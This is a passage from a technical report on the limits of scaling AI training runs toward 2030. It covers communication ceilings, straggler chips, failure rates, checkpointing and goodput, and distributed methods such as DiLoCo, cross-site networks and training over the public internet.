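The comparison doesn't include the utilization cliff. If the cliff were at the original $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, it would be at the bottom of the power range, and communication would be among the first limits to bind. With the batch sizes that now seem realistic, the cliff is at around $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, above the power range. So the critical batch size mostly determines whether parallelism or electricity limits training runs in 2030.

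Data may become a limit before latency does. The run at the latency wall would use 8.8 quadrillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion. AI-generated text could fill some of the gap, but producing it also takes a lot of computation.

Newer estimates have not changed the order much. Epoch AI now expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, well within the range of its earlier study. It also calculated that a unified national project could bring a run of $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP forward to the end of 2027. In that analysis, chips are a tighter constraint than energy.

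The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these trends would support growth of about 4.6-fold a year in the compute used by the largest runs, close to the actual fivefold. Once runs stop getting longer, the largest ones can keep growing fivefold a year only if they use a rising share of the world's chips.

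### Where the largest runs of 2026 stand

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more computation to train than Grok 4, whose training run is the largest in Epoch AI's records. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ calculations. That figure is well below the $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP that the long-run trend implies for late 2026, so either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their largest runs.

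The next table shows how far runs of these sizes are from each ceiling, and how long the largest runs would take to reach it if they kept growing fivefold a year.

| Ceiling | From GPT-6 Astra ($10^{27}$ FLOP) | From the trend ($5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original cliff, $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 20×, 1.9 years | 4×, 0.9 years |
| Cliff with Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, $3 \times 10^{30}$ | 3,000×, 5.0 years | 600×, 4.0 years |
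| Original latency wall, $2 \times 10^{31}$ | 20,000×, 6.2 years | 4,000×, 5.2 years |

When the original analysis appeared in late 2024, Epoch AI expected runs to reach the cliff in around three years. On these figures they would get there between late 2027 and late 2028, close to that forecast. But utilization should not fall much at that point if developers use batches of tens of millions of tokens and racks of 72 GPUs. At fivefold growth, the largest runs would pass $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, the overall limit that Epoch AI estimated for 2030, between early 2029 and early 2030. That is before they would reach the revised cliff, so power and chips are likely to slow the growth of training runs first.

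## Synchronization, slow machines and failures in real training runs

The theoretical ceilings assume that every chip runs at a constant speed and never fails. Measurements from real clusters, which now extend to about 98,000 chips, test both assumptions. Utilization has not fallen much as clusters have grown, but failures could waste a growing share of training time.

### Utilization from 2,000 to 98,000 chips

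Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and Pavan Balaji of Meta presented the training speed at each stage later that year. According to *Llama 3.1*, a collection of notes on the model, each H100 performed 430 trillion useful operations a second (43% utilization) when Meta used 8,192 of them. With 16,384 chips and the same batch of 16 million tokens, each chip's speed fell to 400 trillion (40%), so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast. Speed fell to 380 trillion (the 38% mentioned earlier) in the last stage, when Meta trained on texts of up to 131,000 tokens and had to divide each text among 16 groups of chips.

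In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of cluster sizes. They trained Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, on the Alps supercomputer. To measure *strong scaling*, they kept the job the same, with 16.8 million tokens per batch, and raised the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096. Efficiency at 4,096 GPUs was about 80%, so 128 times as many GPUs did the work about 102 times as fast. Each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, or about 304 trillion useful operations by the six-FLOP rule. That is 31% of the peak of an H100, which is from the same generation as the GPUs in Alps.

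*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test. Meta trained a dense (not mixture-of-experts) model with several trillion parameters on 98,304 H100s in four buildings. Each GPU performed about 450 trillion useful operations a second.

The next table compares these runs with DeepSeek's and with a ByteDance run described in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

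| Run | GPUs | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 44% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 4,096 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, smaller cluster | 8,192 | 43% |
| ByteDance MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, larger cluster | 16,384 | 40% |
| Meta's test, several trillion parameters | 98,304 | 46% |

Utilization shows no downward trend over a 48-fold range of cluster sizes. But the models differ, and the large matrices in a model with several trillion parameters help keep chips busy. Meta's test was also short, and its 46% utilization excludes time lost to failures. Three months at that speed would total about $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, far too little to test the theoretical ceilings.

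### Small exchanges and the placement of jobs

Coles and colleagues found that communication became the main bottleneck for Apertus once the system was stable. The network had bandwidth to spare, but the chips made many small exchanges, and the fixed delay on each one added up. Combining the small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones reduced the problem. The team also found that the network software sent some control messages in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so they waited behind it when the network was busy. Moving them to their own class shortened the delay.

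Distance adds to these delays. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. Latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of a model within one building and sends only gradients between buildings. New communication software shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

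Developers can also speed up training by choosing which chips work together. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang et al., 2025) reports that communication took 30–50% of the time in ByteDance's production training. More than 99% of GPU pairs never exchanged data directly, so the location of the few that did matters a great deal. When a communicating group was spread across more sections of the network, bandwidth fell by up to 17% for exchanges such as the all-reduce and by up to 70% for direct transfers between two chips.

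Each chip belongs to both a data-parallel group and a pipeline group, and a scheduler can't keep the chips in both kinds of group close together. In a test on 96 GPUs, keeping each pipeline group together raised speed by an average of 2.3% for an ordinary model and 1.8% for a mixture-of-experts model. He et al. then built a scheduler that weighs the two kinds of traffic for each job, which made a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs 10.6% faster.

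### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

An all-reduce can't finish until every chip has contributed, so one late chip delays all the others. *TRANSIT* (Kim, Satchanov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on 64 H100s in 16 servers. Cutting one server's network connection from 400 to 100 gigabits a second halved the speed of the whole job.

Larger clusters are more likely to contain a slow chip at any given moment. If each chip independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious slowdown in each step, the chance that at least one of $n$ chips has a serious slowdown in a given step is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$.

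| Chips | Average delay of the slowest chip from ordinary variation | Steps with at least one serious slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9% | practically all |

Ordinary variation slows a huge cluster only slightly more than a moderately large one. Rare faults become much more harmful as clusters grow, because a fault that hardly anyone notices on eight chips affects nearly every step on 100,000. The Apertus team used an NVIDIA software library that occasionally crashed when a job started. At full scale, so many chips loaded it at once that almost every start failed.

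*The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) measured ordinary variation among chips connected by NVLink. It recorded about 300,000 exchanges while four language models trained on groups of four or eight GPUs. All chips finish an exchange at nearly the same moment, so a chip that spends longer in it must have arrived earlier and waited. In groups of eight, waiting took up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. The slowest chip changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a single chip would not have helped.

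Devraj and colleagues traced 78% of the waiting to matrix multiplications that took longer on some GPUs than on others, although every GPU did the same amount of work. One reason is that each GPU adjusts its own clock speed. Fixing the clocks at the same speed reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

To predict the average wait $\tau$ in larger groups, they used the statistics of extreme values:

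$$\tau(n) = b\left[\mu + \sigma\left(\gamma + \ln\frac{n}{m}\right)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the standard deviation of the computing time between exchanges, $n$ is the number of chips in the group, and $m = 4$ is the size of the groups used to fit the formula. The constants $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the fit, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. Every doubling of the group adds the same amount of waiting. The formula correctly predicted how much computing times varied in a job on 128 GPUs. It probably underestimates the waiting in much larger groups, because the measured times included more extreme delays than it assumes.

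Faster links don't shorten this waiting. In the earlier example of 4,096 Rubin GPUs, the tensor traffic took 45 milliseconds per update. If waiting made up 40% of communication time there, communication would take 75 milliseconds in total. The chips could still do all of it during the 178 milliseconds that 16-bit arithmetic takes, but not during the 41 milliseconds that 8-bit arithmetic takes.

The waiting also reduces the benefit of larger NVLink groups. Devraj and colleagues simulated a group of 72 GPUs and found that keeping communication below 12% of each step would require 3.3 times as much bandwidth as standard simulators predict. Expanding the group to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth saved.

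### Heat and congestion

Heat slows some chips more than others. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran models on clusters of 64 H100s, 32 H200s and 32 AMD MI250s. GPUs in poorly cooled positions lowered their clock speeds to avoid overheating, and the cooler ones had to wait for them. Beyond a certain point, processing more tokens at a time made this worse because power use came in sharper bursts. Go and colleagues suggest giving the cooler GPUs more work instead of slowing every GPU to match the hottest. In one case, a power failure in a single server made its GPUs more than four times slower and held up the entire pipeline.

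Heat can have little effect on training speed in a well-run cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, describes a daily variation of 1–2%, caused by higher temperatures around midday.

Network congestion can slow training much more, though the best-known figures come mostly from shared clusters. Kim and colleagues cite two 2024 studies. Crux, by Cao and colleagues, found that competition for the network affected up to about 36% of training jobs in production clusters. CASSINI, by Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella, measured slowdowns of over 30% in some settings. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Falcon, a study by Wu and colleagues, for an average slowdown of about 35%, which includes the effects of both network problems and competing background tasks. A developer who reserves a whole cluster for one run avoids other jobs' traffic, but the run's own transfers can still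 collide.

Operators can reduce congestion by building more capacity between zones of a network. In Meta's network for Llama 3, the chips in a zone could together send seven times as much data as the links to other zones could carry. Si and colleagues report that Meta has since reduced that ratio to 2.8.

### How often large runs fail

Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected. GPU problems, including memory faults, caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. Network switches and cables caused 8.4%, according to Data Center Dynamics.

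That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 chips, this works out to one per chip in almost six years, so a single chip is quite reliable. If the rate per chip stays the same, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

The failure rate per chip varies widely in practice. *TrainMover* reports that Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, about six times the Llama run's rate per chip. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That rate is about 40% lower than Llama's and would mean an interruption every 51 minutes on 98,304 GPUs. But they give a figure of 18 minutes for a cluster of about that size and don't explain why it is so much worse. Extrapolated to a million chips, the 18-minute and 51-minute figures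 give an interruption every two to five minutes.

The causes of interruptions also change as engineers fix the most common ones. Faulty arithmetic had been the leading cause at Meta, but it accounted for only 7.4% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, after the company began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. Main memory became the leading cause, at 22.9%. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s with 40 gigabytes. Larger memories may offset some of the progress in reliability.

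Some faults corrupt a run's results without stopping it. In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Meta traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

### Checkpoints and goodput

To avoid starting over after a failure, developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If a checkpoint takes time $\delta$ and failures occur every $M$ on average, then saving at intervals of $t$ wastes approximately this share of the time:

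$$\frac{\delta}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure destroys half an interval's progress on average. The total is lowest at the interval given by the Young–Daly formula:

$$t_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

Coles and colleagues used this formula for Apertus and saved a checkpoint every 250 updates, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs. Training continued during each save and slowed only slightly.

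*Goodput* is the share of cluster time that produces training progress, excluding checkpoints, repeated work, restarts and waiting. The next table gives estimates for a run that pauses for 10 seconds per checkpoint and has Llama 3.1's failure rate per chip, assuming that failures occur at random, including during restarts.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Goodput, 5-minute restarts | Goodput, 1-minute restarts |
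|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 93% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 76% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 14% | 51% |

The largest cluster, with a million GPUs, often fails again before it has finished restarting. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives the probability that a server with eight GPUs fails within $H$ hours as $1 - e^{-8H/T}$, where $T$ is the average time between failures of one GPU. With a million GPUs instead of eight, the chance of another failure during a five-minute restart is 81%.

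Real training runs have so far kept effective training time high. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports more than 90% on 16,384 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% on about 32,000. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Up to about 32,000 GPUs, better engineering has more than made up for the difficulty of using more chips.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart, which becomes a serious problem at 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues measured how long Meta's system needed to find replacement GPUs, reconnect the cluster, load the checkpoint and complete the first step. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute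 restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Because utilization is 46% during normal operation, the cluster would do useful arithmetic at about 20% of its peak speed overall. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation leaves out the work repeated after each failure.

### Recovering without a full restart

Many failures can be fixed by restarting on the same machines. *Leto* reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs this way, while another study, on 256 GPUs, put the share at 73%. Developers can also keep spare servers ready and store recent checkpoints in the servers' main memory, where they load faster than from disk. *FFTrainer* calculates that recovery from such copies would succeed more than 99% of the time over 12 hours, even with 10,000 servers.

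A larger gain comes from letting the rest of the cluster continue. Salpekar and colleagues divided their 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, the recovery works as follows:

1. The other groups notice that the failed group has stopped responding, remove it from the gradient exchange and repeat the interrupted step.
2. They continue training with 11 copies while the failed group replaces its hardware and restarts.
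3. The recovered group copies the latest weights from a healthy group while the others compute the next step.
4. At the end of that step, the recovered group contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same total as everyone else, makes the same weight update and is back in step.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. Of every 18 minutes, the cluster would train at full strength for 8, run with 11 of its 12 groups for 7 and stand still for 3:

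$$\frac{8 + 7 \times 11/12}{18} \approx 80\%$$

With 80% effective time, the cluster would do useful arithmetic at about 36% of its peak speed, close to Llama 3.1's utilization on a sixth as many chips. But the 80% estimate relies on a single test in which the team shut down one group. The stalls in that test added up to about 4.7 minutes, which would give 71% effective time. A bug caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a system that smooths out sudden changes in power use when all the chips stop at once caused another 45. The team had since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay, but had not repeated the test.

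Dropping a group also makes the batch smaller for a while, which could affect what the model learns. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs with mixture-of-experts models that had 3 billion active parameters. Removing up to three copies at a time caused temporary fluctuations but no lasting difference in the loss or test scores. It is uncertain whether the same holds for much larger models.

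There is little evidence on which recovery method works best at scale. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight methods across seven ways of dividing the work, but on only eight GPUs. So it can show which combinations work at all, but not how much time each would take in a large cluster.

Recovery by groups would need to be much faster in a cluster of a million chips. With groups of 8,192 and Llama 3.1's failure rate, each group would fail about every six hours. If repairs took 10 minutes, fewer than 3% of the groups would be down at any time. But some group would fail about every three minutes, so if each failure stalled the whole cluster for three minutes, there would be no time left for training. Meta's system waits 60 seconds before it treats a group that has stopped responding as failed, and that wait alone would take up a third of the time. Such a cluster would have to detect failures within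 seconds or use a method that doesn't require all groups to wait for one another, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which developers can also use to train across distant data centers.

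## Training across distant data centers

Developers want to train across distant sites mainly because few places can supply the 4 to 16 gigawatts that the largest runs of 2030 may draw. In 2024, the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt, but that five would "take some work". When Epoch AI looked for US gas power plants with spare capacity in 2025, the best one had about 800 megawatts. Utilities also need over 55 months to process grid connection requests for 200 megawatts or more. Shilov (2026) reports that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single data centers, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*.

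Linking sites could also allow larger training runs without new chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each of the largest data centers held less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Even during a software intelligence explosion, a developer could enlarge its biggest run by combining sites it already controls.

### What distance adds

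A message takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so between sites 1,000 km apart it takes about 5 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long as between racks in the same building. Hollow fibre, which carries light through air instead of glass, would shorten the delay by about a third.

Delays of this length rule out tensor parallelism between sites. In the earlier example of a model with 96 blocks, every token passes through 192 all-reduces, one per block in the forward pass and one per block in the backward pass. Over 1,000 km these would take at least 0.96 seconds, while the arithmetic for the whole update takes 178 milliseconds. Data parallelism suits long distances much better because it needs only one exchange per update.

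Bandwidth is also scarcer between sites than within them. Epoch AI calculates that in one second, a 10-gigabit business internet connection could exchange the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters. Large developers therefore need dedicated fibre.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a network for the $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP training run discussed earlier. The design puts data centers near 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 racks. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch proportional to its computing capacity. Only data parallelism spans multiple sites.

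With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the sites have 4.8 seconds for each update. Epoch AI wanted the gradient exchange to take at most 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, so that it would add no more than five days to a 100-day run. The exchange time has two parts:

- *Propagation.* The partial sums travel once around the ring, which takes $4{,}800 \times 5$ microseconds, or 24 milliseconds. The switches along the way add less than one.
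- *Transmission.* At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is $10^{15}$ bits). At 6 petabits per second, each link needs about 190 milliseconds to carry them.

The 214-millisecond total meets the target. A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. But an average site would have 160,000 GPUs, so each would send only about 37 gigabits per second over the link, less than a tenth of what a GPU's ordinary network connection can carry.

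The network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The racks would cost another $150 billion. Of the $410 million, $290 million is for the fibre ring, at about $53,000 per kilometre to bury the fibre and $6,700 per kilometre to buy it. Switches make up the other $120 million.

The design works only with very large batches. With 4 million tokens per batch, the same run would have about 17 milliseconds per update to finish in 100 days. The signal alone takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, so the run would miss that deadline even with unlimited bandwidth and infinitely fast chips. The next table shows how much time the exchanges would add to the run if they never overlapped with arithmetic.

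| Batch size | Time per update | Added at 6 petabits per second | Added with unlimited bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 17 ms | 1,240 days | 139 days |
| 63 million tokens | 272 ms | 79 days | 9 days |
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 s | 4.5 days | 0.5 days |

At DeepSeek's batch size of 63 million tokens, the run would take almost 180 days instead of 100. Sending gradients during the backward pass could hide part of the delay. Whether synchronized training across half a continent is feasible therefore depends on how far the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of training data.

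Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and building in many places requires permits from many authorities. A spread-out network also can't adopt new training methods that need heavy communication. Epoch AI thinks companies will favour several sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

### DiLoCo

Developers can reduce their dependence on large batches and fast links by exchanging data less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), in which each site trains alone for many updates at a time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure:

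1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site makes $H$ updates on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An *outer optimizer* treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.
6. Every site replaces its own weights with the new shared ones and starts again.

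In symbols, with $M$ sites,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{shared}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{shared}}, \Delta)$$

where $\theta_{\text{shared}}$ is the shared starting point and $\theta_m$ the weights at site $m$ after its $H$ updates.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted $\Delta$, the new weights would be the mean of the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses *momentum*, which carries part of each outer update into the next, so movements in a consistent direction build up. This gives a much better model than plain averaging. Charles and colleagues found that momentum helps even with a single copy of the model. That setup saves no communication, but it reached a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size they tuned.

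They mostly used $H = 30$. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the 10-gigawatt design with 4 million tokens per batch, exchanging every 500 updates would leave 8.6 seconds between exchanges, far more than the 214 milliseconds each one takes.

But DiLoCo wouldn't fully fix that design. The chips within each site would still have only 17 milliseconds per update, and by the earlier calculation, H100 nodes need at least 125 milliseconds for a model with 100 blocks. DiLoCo can partly ease this problem, because Charles and colleagues found that it works well with considerably larger batches than ordinary data parallelism.

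### The streaming and decoupled versions

Plain DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast link that is idle most of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo*, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few updates later. Sending 4-bit numbers also reduces the traffic. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

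Streaming DiLoCo still requires the sites to keep pace with one another, so a slow or broken one delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* removes that requirement. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into *learners*, each with its own copy of the model, and add a *syncer* that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights. It works as follows:

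1. Each learner trains at its own speed and reports its progress to the syncer after every update.
2. The syncer collects one of 24 fragments of the model from the learners that are ready. A single learner is enough, but the syncer waits briefly for others when it has time to spare.
3. It merges the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and applies the outer optimizer.
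4. It sends the new fragment to all learners, which adopt it without having stopped training.
5. A learner that has been offline for long copies the weights and optimizer statistics from a healthy one before it rejoins.

Merging is harder with more learners, because their changes to the weights point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging $M$ such changes shortens the result by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$, so the outer optimizer would need new settings whenever the number of learners changed. Douillard, Rush and colleagues avoid this for most of the model by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7% to 54.5%.

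*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronization in another way, by mixing the copies of the model only approximately instead of making them identical. The copies spend less time waiting, but training can become less stable if they drift too far apart.

### Simulated and real results

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard 2026), reports that in simulations the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, against 198 for ordinary data parallelism. The simulated model has 5 billion parameters and is trained at eight data centers that each compute for one second per update. Both figures are the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cuts the requirement to about a quarter, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues give 3.3 gigabits per second for the same method with 16-bit numbers.

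In a second simulation, with 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo reached a goodput of 88%, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism that stops completely after every failure. A fairer comparison is with data parallelism that keeps running on fewer chips during repairs, which reached 58%.

The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, about six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, but only tens of seconds for a system to reorganize after a failure. Meta's restarts on 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues give a rule of thumb that $M$ learners have about the same goodput as a single synchronized cluster with $1/M$ as many chips. For example, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total have about the same goodput as one cluster of 150,000.

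Douillard reports that, in real training runs, Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data parallelism. The gap is about as large as the differences among the data-parallel runs.

In another real test, the Google team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using eight learners and connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Updates took about as long as with all the learners in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism was more than 20 times slower over the same connections, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this a "somewhat contrived comparison", because a developer planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

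If the method worked equally well for the model in Epoch AI's design, each link would carry one fragment at 4 bits per value, or 12 terabits, every 4.8 seconds. That is 2.5 terabits per second, well within the capacity of existing long-distance cables, instead of 6 petabits per second.

### What more copies cost

Between exchanges, each copy of the model learns only from its own data, so the copies drift apart. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of various sizes with one to eight copies. The table shows the difference in loss relative to ordinary data parallelism, with positive numbers meaning a higher, and therefore worse, loss.

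| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more copies of the model raises the loss, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. Models with 4 and 10 billion parameters did better with two copies than with data parallelism, as expected from the trend.

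Even a 1% difference in loss matters, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Epoch AI estimates that using eight copies instead of one is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less computation, and that 10,000 copies would require about 6 times as much computation as centralized training. By the same extrapolation, the 23 sites of the 10-gigawatt design would need about 1.8 times as much, so a 100-day run would take about 180 days. This is probably too pessimistic for a model with trillions of parameters, because the penalty has shrunk as models have grown. The penalty also gives developers with good fibre connections a reason to keep using ordinary data parallelism, which avoids it.

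The tests have all been small compared with frontier training. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), the first DiLoCo models had 60 to 400 million parameters and trained on at most eight A100s. A related system, Photon, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters at as many as five sites on different continents, with one or two H100s at each. The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments included a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If the largest training runs of late 2026 are on trend, they use more than 100,000 times as much compute.

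### Training over the public internet

Some groups go further and train models on computers owned by many different people and linked by ordinary internet connections. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

The company Prime Intellect made such training practical for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, by using DiLoCo to exchange data only once every 100 updates and sending that data as 8-bit numbers. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for 7 minutes. Sending only the largest changes to the weights can reduce the traffic further, and Covenant AI has used this technique on a 72-billion-parameter model.

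With DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven pipeline stages, so that a consumer GPU had to hold only one stage. It compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage trained independently and occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

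Anyone could join the run, and 330 computers contributed over 40 days, often leaving and rejoining. The model trained on 500 billion tokens and ended with nearly the same loss as a centrally trained one. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized H100 system. In smaller tests, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in the averaging.

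At 170,000 tokens a second, the network still did only about as much useful arithmetic as 23 H100s running at the speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1. The whole run used about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1.

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop training runs over the internet from growing much larger, but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest of these runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest centralized ones. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Even if both trends continued, they would need five and a half years to catch up.

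Internet projects would also have trouble gathering enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would support a training run of about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. That would have been the largest run in 2025 but is below the trend for late 2026. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Frontier companies have little reason to join such networks because they can afford more efficient data centers.

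Training over the internet could matter for regulation even if the resulting models remain well behind the frontier. Many proposals for monitoring AI development rely on large training runs happening in a few big, easily identified facilities, so models trained over the internet could escape such monitoring.

### Company networks in 2026

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent account of a very large cluster, describes a single site in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta has linked hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings to work as one machine. Meta is expanding the site to about a million GPUs. It trained its Muse Wonder models there, with goodput above 85% in the main training stage. Interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, close to the rate in the Llama 3.1 run.

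Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four regions is probably the most advanced public test of training across distant sites. Google split the training of its much larger Gemini 2.5 model among buildings that Epoch AI believes were close together. Epoch AI also reports that in 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. That year, Microsoft described plans for a network that would let a single training run use data centers in several distant regions.

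Suppliers now sell equipment for such connections, which the industry calls *scale-across* networking. Shilov names Google, Cisco and Marvell as companies pursuing it. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system from WhiteFiber that joins data centers over 83 km of fibre, with a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. If that bandwidth is available in each direction, two sites could exchange 16-bit gradients for a model with 2 trillion parameters in about a quarter of a second. This would add just over 1% to the training time of a run with DeepSeek's 20-second updates.

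None of these companies has described training a frontier model across sites hundreds of kilometres apart. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because developers now publish little about how they train their largest models.

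## Reinforcement learning and the speed at which models generate text

After a model has learned to predict existing text, developers usually train it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, is text the model has to generate. Generating text is much more serial than learning from existing text, so reinforcement learning adds a limit that more chips can't remove.

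### Why models write one token at a time

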